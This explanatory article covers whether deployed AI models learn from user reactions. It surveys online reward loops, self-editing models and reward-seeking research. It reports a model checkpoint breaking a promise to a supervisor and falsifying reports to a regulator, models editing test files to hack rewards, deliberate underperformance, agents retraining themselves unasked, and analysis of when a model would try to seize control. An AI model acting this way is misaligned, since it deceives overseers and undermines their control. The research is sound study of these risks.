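OpenAI's router for GPT-5 learned only which model should answer a message. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on real signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response and whether answers were correct. For instance, if people often switched to the slower reasoning model after asking about tax, training could make the router send tax questions to that model from the start. OpenAI didn't say how often it deployed a retrained router, so "continuously" could mean every few minutes or every few weeks.

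Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder. Those figures measure the effect of having a router, not how much it improved by learning from users.

Most people no longer have automatic model switching in ChatGPT. Free users and those on the cheapest plan lost it first, and Plus and Pro subscribers lost it on September 14, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. Business customers also have a setting that adds thinking time automatically, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't mention in either document whether it still trains these remaining features on users' reactions.

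The claims about Grok are bolder and much vaguer. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X, its developer xAI said that the site's millions of users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", as CBS News reported. That could just mean that engineers read complaints. In March 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.20 was getting weekly upgrades, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a retailer's blog. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which xAI deploys the model, collects feedback, trains on it and tests the result on users. Neither source explains what counts as reward or what share of the weekly changes came from new weights rather than, say, a new system prompt. Frequent updates to Grok are believable, and xAI may be training it in a loop like Cursor's, but this evidence doesn't establish that.

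The technique is public, and any company with enough users could build something similar. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* is an open-source demonstration of a similar loop for code suggestions. The system treats a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, trains the model on the result and sends the new weights back to the coding tool.

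### Whose reward changes whose answers?

In Cursor's loop, the whole service, including the training servers, learns online. Users' reactions in the morning change the weights, and the new weights change what users get in the afternoon. Each running copy of Composer only receives new weights and doesn't learn anything itself, like the actors in a large training system.

The reward also comes from a crowd. When the training software updates the weights on $N$ interactions at once, it averages their effects:

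$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Each interaction has only $1/N$ of the influence it would have alone. At 100,000 tokens per interaction, which is long but realistic for a coding agent, even one billion tokens would contain 10,000 interactions.

Suppose 10,000 users of the toy model each get answer A. Of these, 7,000 approve, for a reward of 1, and 3,000 don't, for a reward of 0. With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1, the average advantage is

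$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times (-0.5) = 0.2$$

This raises A's logit by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.1, so A goes from 50% to about 55%. The 3,000 people who disliked A now get it more often. If one of them had approved instead, A's probability would be about 0.0025 percentage points higher, and detecting that difference would take hundreds of millions of sampled answers.

If only one user in the batch asked about an obscure programming language, their reaction could have an outsized effect on the model's answers about it, because few other examples would influence the same behaviour. To find that effect, Cursor would have to train again without the interaction and compare the two checkpoints, and the user has no practical way to detect it.

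With memory, a single high rating was enough to start the refund agent's habit. A memory store can let one person's reward strongly affect that person's later sessions. Pooled retraining spreads the effect of that reward across all users, so the person who gave it sees almost none of it. Anthropic's practice of separating ratings from user IDs is consistent with this, since training a shared model doesn't require knowing who gave each rating.

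The company decides how many users to pool. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on how their own programmers work. In a team of 50, one person who rejects every suggestion of a certain kind might well notice the next checkpoint making fewer of them. But a smaller pool has fewer reactions to average, so the training signal would be noisier.

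## Can a model's weights change while it is being used?

Cursor takes about five hours to turn users' reactions into new weights. Some research systems change weights within a single conversation, and a few do so at every token. These systems differ in whether reward drives the change and whether the change lasts into the next session.

| Method | What drives the change | Does it outlast the session? |
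|---|---|---|
| Layers that learn from their input | Prediction errors, without any reward | Normally not |
| Reinforcement learning on test questions | Reward from the model's own votes or from a program | Only if someone keeps the new weights |
| Self-editing | Grades or test scores | Yes, once someone deploys the edited copy |
| Training on live conversation | Users' replies, turned into rewards and hints | Yes |
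| Sleep | Similarity to the model's own earlier output, and test scores | Yes |

### Layers that learn from the text they process

A test-time training layer contains a small network whose weights change as the layer processes text. This network has a fixed size and replaces a cache that would grow with every token. Researchers call its weights fast weights, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. The rest of the model's weights do not change.

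In the simplest version, the fast weights form a matrix $W$. The fixed weights turn token $t$ into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and $W$ should output the value when it receives the key. The layer measures the error and takes one gradient step to reduce it:

$$\ell_t(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|v_t - W k_t\|^2 \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Suppose $W$ is a single number that starts at 0, the key and the value are both 1, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. The error is 1, so $W$ becomes 0.5. If the same pair comes up again, the error is 0.5 and $W$ becomes 0.75.

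MemRL's values follow the same kind of rule, but their target is an external reward, while this layer's target comes from the text itself. The layer's formula has no term for whether anyone liked the model's output. If a user types "2 out of 10", the layer stores those tokens as it would store a date. They may affect the next reply, but only as any other text in the context might.

Titans, a design by Google researchers, uses a deeper network in place of the matrix and lets old contents fade. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design called Hope, which has a chain of blocks that change at different rates. One block might change every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, each time using the errors that have built up since its last update. The slower blocks hold information for longer.

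Some released models already use layers like this. Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, combines ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, which apply nearly the same update as the formula above and add a decay factor. Serving software normally starts each new conversation with an empty matrix, as it does with the KV cache, so one could equally well call $W$ a set of activations. $W$ is short-term memory, and its contents disappear with the context.

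### Reward from the model's own votes

*TTRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on test questions whose answers nobody has supplied. The model answers each question many times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. *SelectTTRL* (2026), which applies the method to a chosen subset of questions, gives the rule as

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(y_j) = a\} \qquad r(y) = \mathbf{1}\{f(y) = \hat{a}\}$$

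Here $f$ extracts the final answer from a response, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. GRPO then uses the rewards to update the weights, and the update is the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

Even so, *TTRL* reports that the trained model can do better than the majority vote that supplied its rewards, and nearly as well as a model trained on the same questions with the true answers. One reason is that a wrong vote can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose the true answer is 7. Of 16 responses, five give 3, three give 7, and the other eight each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 3, so the software wrongly rewards five responses and wrongly withholds reward from three, but it correctly gives the other eight a reward of 0. Training still makes 3 more likely on this question, so any gain has to come from other questions.

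The vote sometimes picks the wrong answer because 16 responses are too few to show which answer the model gives most often. Sampling more responses fixes that, but it doesn't help if the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that this second error generally can't be identified without outside information. Their method makes smaller updates where the vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings, but it addresses only the error caused by too few responses. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and adds a way to learn from answers that are probably wrong.

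TTRL trains on a whole set of questions, whereas *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains on a single hard problem, using a program to score each attempt on a continuous scale. It aims to find one exceptional solution, so the average quality of the attempts doesn't matter. The method doesn't yet work with pass-or-fail rewards. On a problem hard enough to need it, nearly every attempt would fail, so the model would have almost nothing to learn from.

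Both methods use reward to change weights at test time. After a search for one solution, the engineer can save the solution and delete the new weights, in which case the reward has no effect on the next task. If the engineer keeps the weights, the reward may also affect the model's performance on later tasks. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* cites an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning on a single maths problem also improved a model's answers to other problems from the same collection.

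### Models that edit themselves

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model to write its own training text. The model receives a passage and writes text based on it, called a self-edit. Software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy. The self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the copy has improved and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to write successful kinds of self-edit. The model therefore learns from reward how to write self-edits, but the facts in them get into the weights through ordinary imitation of the text.

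Behrouz and colleagues compared SEAL with simpler methods on questions about a passage that was no longer in the context. The original model answered 31.9% correctly, compared with 33.4% after fine-tuning without self-generated text and 46.7% with SEAL.

In November 2026, two groups let language models change weights without gradients. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the maths ability of a far smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra traced the smaller model's repetitive output to a problem in its weights and edited 0.016% of them. The smaller model's score on a standard maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

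Later that month, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 do the same job on itself. At the start of a session, the model receives graded answers to practice problems. It can then write Python code that reads and changes a copy of its weights, and it has 20 chances to run the copy or inspect its activations. To test an edit, the software runs the original and the edited copy on the same problems with the same random seeds and reports the difference in accuracy. The software blocks gradients and optimizers, so every change comes from code the model wrote. The model doing the editing keeps its original weights throughout.

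Before the model submits an edit, the software tests it on 256 practice problems that the model couldn't use during the session. The model gets the result and decides whether to submit or withdraw. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Three of those sessions ended with no edit worth keeping, and in the other two the final check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each of the three edits it submitted.

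| Session | Edit | Final check | 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 in seven layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Subtracted a measured direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The edit from session 8 raised accuracy on the new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain far too large to be chance. The gain from the session 1 edit could easily be zero. Yet both edits got the same score in the final check. That check had a standard error of 1.2 points and cut answers off at a quarter of the length allowed in the main test. It seems good enough to reject useless edits but not to rank the useful ones.

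Fan and colleagues also say that the model keeps getting better from session to session. The evidence for this is weak, because every session started from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. Three unrelated results would also come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The experiment shows that a model can improve itself once, but not whether such improvements accumulate.

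Much of the improvement comes from the model finishing its answers. The original model often found the right answer and then failed to stop, and in one case it repeated a sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. After the edit from session 8, fewer answers ran out of tokens. Raising the time-step bias makes the matrices in the Gated DeltaNet layers fade faster, which may help the model get out of a loop, though this is only a guess.

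The smaller models in the family failed for different reasons. About 90% of the 2-billion-weight model's code runs failed, and it never tested itself. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. Its tests showed that the edited copy solved nothing, but it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm, and it submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The largest model compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers, and changed its approach when a test went badly.

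But the comparison between sizes is based on very few sessions. The smaller models also worked without the final check, which would have shown the 9-billion-weight model that its edit had done severe damage. When the largest model worked without the check too, it withdrew its edit in one session and gained 1.1 points in another, where its tests were shorter.

The model receives the grades as text and uses them to choose what to change and what to keep, whereas in a policy gradient the grades scale the update. The result still meets the test for learning from reward if someone deploys the edited copy. However, the grades came from practice problems, not from users' reactions.

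### Training on conversation as it happens

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from users' reactions while they use it. It works with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Four parts run at the same time: the user's own device, a server that runs the model, a judge that scores the model's replies, and a trainer that updates the weights. Users never wait for training, because the server switches to new weights only at set points.

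The score for an action comes from what happens after it. If a user replies "you should have checked the file first", the judge (another language model) labels the agent's previous action +1, −1 or 0. It does this several times, and the most common label becomes the reward. A passing test or an error message can take the place of the user's reply.

The reply also contains advice that a single number would lose. The judge therefore writes a short hint, such as an instruction to check the file first, when the reply contains a useful correction. The software adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how it changes the model's probability for each token. Suppose the model gives a token a 40% chance without the hint and 5% with it. The difference in log-probability is

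$$\ln 0.05 - \ln 0.40 \approx -2.1$$

and training makes that token less likely even when the hint is absent. To keep one token from having too much influence, the software limits the difference to between −1 and 1. The trainer combines this with the ordinary reward and updates the weights after every 16 samples.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers without the bold text and numbered lists typical of AI, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Every session opened with a fixed message that didn't mention these preferences, so if the model's first reply satisfied them, the model must have retained something from earlier sessions. The table shows the average number of sessions the system needed before its first reply was right three sessions in a row. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems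 that don't change the weights.

| Method | All three users share a model | Each user has a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster than saving notes. For the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Changing the weights had an advantage only when the users shared a model. The three users also did different jobs, so their preferences rarely conflicted. If two teachers shared a model and one wanted warm comments while the other wanted blunt ones, the weights would get opposite rewards for the same kind of request.

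The users were also simulated, and their preferences were ones a program can check, such as a grading response of at least 100 tokens. The main tests used a model with 4 billion weights. OpenClaw-RL is still the clearest case among these systems of reward during use changing a language model's weights and therefore its behaviour in later sessions.

### Forgetting and the sleep framework

Learning this way can cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of older skills. The update rule for fast weights shows how this happens.

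Let $W$ be the row of numbers (1, 0). For the key (1, 0), it outputs 1, which is correct. Now the model has to learn that the key (0.6, 0.8) should give 0. At the moment it gives 0.6, so the error is −0.6. With a step size of 1, the update is

$$W = (1,\ 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.64,\ -0.48)$$

The new key now gives exactly 0, but the old key gives 0.64 instead of 1, even though the old fact hasn't changed. This happens because the two keys overlap. If the new key had been (0, 1), the old key would still give 1.

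The sleep framework, which Google Research presented in October 2026, tries to avoid this by giving new knowledge its own weights. While the model is awake, its fast blocks change as it processes text. Before a scheduled update overwrites what a fast block holds, the model stops taking input and sleeps. Software then activates a small set of new weights in the next, slower block and trains only those, so that the model can still do what it could before the fast block changed.

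Most of this training is distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities. The teacher is the model as it was before the update, and the student is the updated model with the extra weights. Behrouz and colleagues found that the student could hold the knowledge without using it well, so they added a reward. The student receives the start of a text that the teacher generated, continues it, and earns

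$$r = \gamma\, r_{\text{meaning}} + (1 - \gamma)\, r_{\text{wording}}$$

The first part of the reward is 1 if the continuation means the same as the teacher's and 0 if it doesn't. The second part is lower the more changes it takes to turn one text into the other. If a 20-token continuation has the right meaning but four tokens need changing, the two parts are 1 and 0.8, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ the reward is 0.9.

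This reward measures how faithful the model is to its own earlier output. A user's complaint might remain in the text that the model consolidates, but whether the user was pleased or angry doesn't directly affect the score. The model sleeps on a fixed schedule, counted in tokens.

The second stage, dreaming, is an extended version of SEAL. The model writes training texts and is rewarded for each text that makes a copy trained on it do better on a chosen measure. In the experiments, the measures were tests such as question answering. If a company used users' ratings as the measure instead, the model would learn from users' reward during sleep.

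Removing dreaming lowered the full system's score on the questions about a missing passage from 48.9% to 35.7%. SEAL scored 46.7%. Removing the imitation reward had a smaller effect, lowering an 8-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME from 79.2% to 76.8%. In a test of forgetting, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. Ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains, while a model with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

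The name is easy to confuse with product features called dreaming. ChatGPT has one, and Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes one for Claude. Both work on stored memories and don't train the model.

### Why most chatbots still have fixed weights

A company could give each user personal weights by storing a low-rank adapter for each one instead of a full copy of the model. A low-rank adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. But each user's adapter still needs its own training runs and a judge to supply the rewards.

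Weights are also the wrong place to store many things that users want a system to remember. In *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution*, Ji, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about tables using a set of software commands. It got 96.5% of the commands right. When the researchers renamed the commands, this fell to 54.0%, because training had fixed the old names in the weights. A note listing the command names would have been easy to edit. But for proving theorems, saved notes raised success by less than 3%. Ji and colleagues conclude that facts likely to change belong in memory and stable skills belong in the weights.

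Testing may be the hardest obstacle. OpenAI's checks before a release include hands-on trials by experts, and no company could repeat those for every user after every 16 samples. An automatic check is faster, but it catches only the problems it measures. The one in the self-rewriting experiment measured accuracy in maths, so an edit that improved maths but weakened the model's refusals would have passed. Fan and colleagues recommend that every new version a model makes of itself be evaluated for safety and approved by a person before use. But people may not always be the ones who start such changes. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, describes agents that retrained their own underlying model without being asked.

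As of late 2026, no major general-purpose chatbot is known to update its language model's weights from a user's reactions during a conversation. Some models in use have fast-weight layers, but these learn without reward and start afresh each time. OpenClaw-RL's code is public, so anyone with an open model and enough computing power can run a personal agent that updates its weights from its user's reactions. Among commercial products, Cursor's loop has come closest to doing this.

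## Can a model pursue reward when no reward arrives?

Reward can affect a model long after training ends, because the changes it made to the weights remain. It is harder to tell whether training can also leave a model trying to get reward, so that it acts as if it were being graded even when nobody is grading the conversation.

### Habits that outlive their payoff

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right.

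A rat that stops getting food for pressing a lever will gradually stop pressing it. An agent with fixed weights can't lose a habit this way. It will run right as readily on the thousandth level as on the first, whether or not a coin is there.

Running right isn't the same as pursuing reward, though. In training, "go to the coin", "go right" and "do whatever gets reward" would all have earned the same reward, so something other than the size of the reward must determine which of them a network learns.

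### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training a network with reward doesn't automatically make reward its goal. Suppose a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that led to the reward, mostly those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later, the agent becomes capable enough to work out that pressing the button would cause an update. Turner thinks this gives it no reason to press the button, because its training never strengthened computations aimed at the button and pressing it wouldn't put any rubbish in the bin.

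Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim for reward, just as evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without making this their goal. Training that selects for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If the only red object in a level is the one that earns reward, training favours going to red objects as much as it favours getting reward.

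*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) restates part of this argument with an analogy to dog training. Ringer thinks reinforcement learning is more like breeding the dogs that sit and killing the others than like giving a dog a biscuit each time it sits, as people often imagine. Ringer's reason is that no dog in the breeding process ever gets a biscuit.

A language model has processed a lot of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it can represent reward without receiving it. Some networks also receive reward as an input, including the ones that learned to play bandits. Ringer therefore goes too far in concluding that, because a model never receives reward, it can't learn the goal of getting more. Turner's more modest claim, that reward isn't automatically the goal, is consistent with both points.

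### Why training might still produce reward-seekers

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that working out what the grader will accept is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward. Suppose a grader marks 95 out of 100 tasks correctly, but on the other five it gives the point to a wrong answer. A model that does every task as intended earns 95 points, while one that gives whatever answer the grader accepts earns 100, so training favours the second model. The same strategy works for maths, programming and conversation, so many different tasks can strengthen it.

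It may also be hard to remove. On tasks that the grader marks correctly, the two models give the same answers and get the same reward, so training on more of these tasks doesn't favor one over the other.

Networks that have learned to learn from reward are another possible kind of reward-seeker. One could say the bandit networks pursued reward, but they had to keep receiving it to do so. A language model may be able to pursue reward without receiving any, because it can guess from the task what a grader would accept.

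Some people took reward hacking by recent language models as evidence against Turner. Turner later replied that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring answer, such as writing the expected test results directly into its code. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it. Turner thinks that almost all observed cases are specification gaming. One piece of evidence for this is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an experiment in which a model was gradually led towards changing its own reward function but almost never did so.

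Turner did withdraw one argument. He had assumed that a system early in its training would know nothing about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models do know about reward by then, and Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task and interferes with the reward signal to get it.

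To test whether a model is pursuing reward, researchers could change what it believes about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. This is a better test than reading the model's written reasoning, which can't settle the question. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating something it learned from text about AI.

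### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a test of this kind in July 2026. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

The easiest way to change this belief is to put information about the grader in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But capable models often suspect they are being tested. When GPT-5.5 got a prompt in which the grader and the user wanted different things, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. Siding with the user could itself be an attempt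 to please whoever was running the test.

So the researchers trained the beliefs into the model's weights. A language model wrote thousands of fake news articles, memos and academic papers about what OpenAI's automated code grader prefers and what another authority prefers. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. In one set of documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions and the users prefer for-loops, which are both valid ways to build a list in Python. The researchers trained one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents and a second copy to predict documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only these preferences and never how AI models respond to them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

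Both copies then wrote code. If $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the feature appears when the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers the alternative. The second is how often it appears when the preferences are reversed. If a model uses comprehensions in 80% of programs in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model follows the other authority's preference more often than the grader's.

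An earlier version of the test changed a model's beliefs about only one authority, and it didn't work. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law preferred comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it used comprehensions. A model trying to help users could similarly infer that the users share the grader's preferences. Giving the two authorities opposing preferences rules out this explanation.

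### Checking the test on models with known aims

To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with one meant to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was meant to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version meant to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

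They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. These models had earned reward when their code passed tests, and had learned to edit the test files. The table shows the average grader gap on short Python tasks, measured by the use of list comprehensions.

| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
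| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

If a model had learned only to edit test files, we wouldn't expect it to change how it builds lists. The documents didn't mention editing tests either. So the larger gaps suggest the training produced a broader tendency to do what the grader rewards, at least in gpt-oss-120b. Kimi's change was much smaller, which matches Redwood's impression that its training had less effect.

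### The rise during o3's training

The main experiment used o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference.

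Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The average gap changed much less for pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership. If the rise were only due to later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, the gaps for those pairs should have grown too.

The rise was strong on short Python tasks and on a task that involved keeping a promise. It was smaller on moral dilemmas with a coding component and on a set of agentic programming exercises, where it was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs. One possible reason is that models didn't always recall the documents during more complex tasks, even when they could answer direct questions about them.

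The promise task also measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete the task without that tool. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. They taught the other copy the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

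| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the grader ran tests on the code, it made the promise and used the tool anyway. The effect was also much larger for the late checkpoint on a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

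The late checkpoint had broken the promise at nearly the same rate before training on any of the documents, so the result doesn't show that the documents taught it to lie. Most of the gap comes from the other copy, which usually kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. So the test measures how much a model's honesty depends on its beliefs about the grader, and a model could have a large gap whether it was usually honest or usually dishonest.

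The procedure used no reward at any stage, including when the model broke the promise. The researchers put the beliefs in by training the copies to predict text, and the weights stayed fixed during the tests. The preferences in the documents were invented, so the model was responding to a false belief about reward. This is good evidence that a model can act as if it wants reward, but not that reward received during use changes what a model does later.

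The study covers a single training run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures may not apply to the o3 that people used. Training on the documents could also have changed the copies in unintended ways. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up post about the study, gives an example in which researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that some of its knowledge would be removed if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would hold back. Its reasoning sometimes showed that it believed the removal had already happened, and it did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer smart enough to do well.

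The same post points out that the results can't distinguish a model that pleases the grader as an end in itself from one that does so for another reason, such as to avoid being modified. To tell these apart, it suggests changing what the model believes will happen if it displeases the grader. This should make little difference if the model pleases the grader only as an end in itself.

### Internal signs of a grader

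Some models represent a grader internally without mentioning one. Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

Anthropic trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on Claude Fable 5's activations and found that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to exploit for reward. This difference grew over training. When the researchers altered the activations to suppress the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation helped produce the rewarded behaviour. But a model can represent a grader without trying to please it,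 just as it can represent a user's opinion and disagree.

Demircan and colleagues found a prediction-error feature in Llama that looks more like a value signal than the grader representations do. However, that feature depended on rewards in the context, while the grader representations can appear without any.

Both are patterns of activations, so they last only moments, and any traces they leave in the cache or the text normally disappear when the session ends. But the weights can produce the same pattern again when a similar task comes up. Grader awareness could therefore appear in every session without carrying over from one to the next, just as a calculator gives the same answer each day without storing the previous one.

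### What a reward-seeker might do after deployment

If a model did learn to pursue reward, it isn't obvious what it would do in a product that gives none. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen says the answer is ambiguous, but thinks the model could plausibly act as though it were still in training.

A reward-seeking model might be "conditioning", meaning that it does whatever would earn the most reward if it were in training, however unlikely it thinks that is. Or it might be "non-conditioning", meaning that it gives less weight to reward the more confident it is that nobody is training it, so its other motives have more influence.

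Suppose a coding model can take a shortcut that a grader would reward with 1 point. Its other motives, such as wanting to help the user, favour honest work by 0.2 points. If the model is a non-conditioning reward-seeker and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is in training, the shortcut is worth $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ points to it. This is less than 0.2, so it does the honest work. At a 50% chance, the shortcut is worth 0.5 points, so it takes the shortcut. A conditioning reward-seeker takes the shortcut in both cases.

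Training may favour conditioning, because a model that wrongly concludes it has been deployed might stop trying and lose reward. Mallen notes that this pressure could be weak. If, during training, a model is always less sure that it has been deployed than it will be in real use, training can't penalise what it would do at that higher level of confidence.

Reward also isn't the only thing such a model might pursue. Mallen uses "fitness-seekers" for a wider group of models that aim for something closely tied to being selected by training. One kind cares about the reward for the whole task. Another cares only about the return on its present action, which is the sum of later rewards with more distant ones counting for less:

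$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

When a language model gets a single reward at the end of a task, as is common, these two kinds behave the same way. A deployment influence-seeker differs because it wants developers to deploy it and would give up reward for that. If developers honestly offered maximum reward for some harmful act in an isolated test, a pure reward-seeker that believed them should accept. An influence-seeker should refuse, because accepting could stop the developers from deploying it.

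These cases are idealised, and Mallen expects real motives to be mixed. They still show why removing one kind of motive can backfire, because developers who keep training against models that openly grab reward may end up with models that hide what they are pursuing.

This kind of goal might also change during use. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that seeking reward may stop making sense to a model once it is deployed, and that reflecting on this could lead it to adopt other goals. A model with fixed weights would lose the new goal at the end of the session, but a memory store or further training could pass it on. This is a hypothesis about future systems, and the experiments with o3 didn't test it.

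### Telling the model that its score is assured

If a model pursues reward, developers could try to remove the incentive by giving it the reward in advance. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares this to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but someone who has eaten can concentrate on other things. A high score costs a company almost nothing, so it could promise one for any work that doesn't undermine its control of the model.

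The proposal includes a way to find out how much to offer. Developers give the model a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. They adjust the guaranteed reward until the model is about equally willing to take either. In theory, a model that gets this reward and has no other unwanted aims would try to take control only if its chance of success were higher than

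$$0.99 \times P(\text{the developers keep their promise})$$

The threshold is 99% if the model fully trusts the developers, and it falls to 49.5% if the model thinks there is a 50% chance that they will keep their word. The scheme therefore depends on trust, but developers routinely test models with made-up situations.

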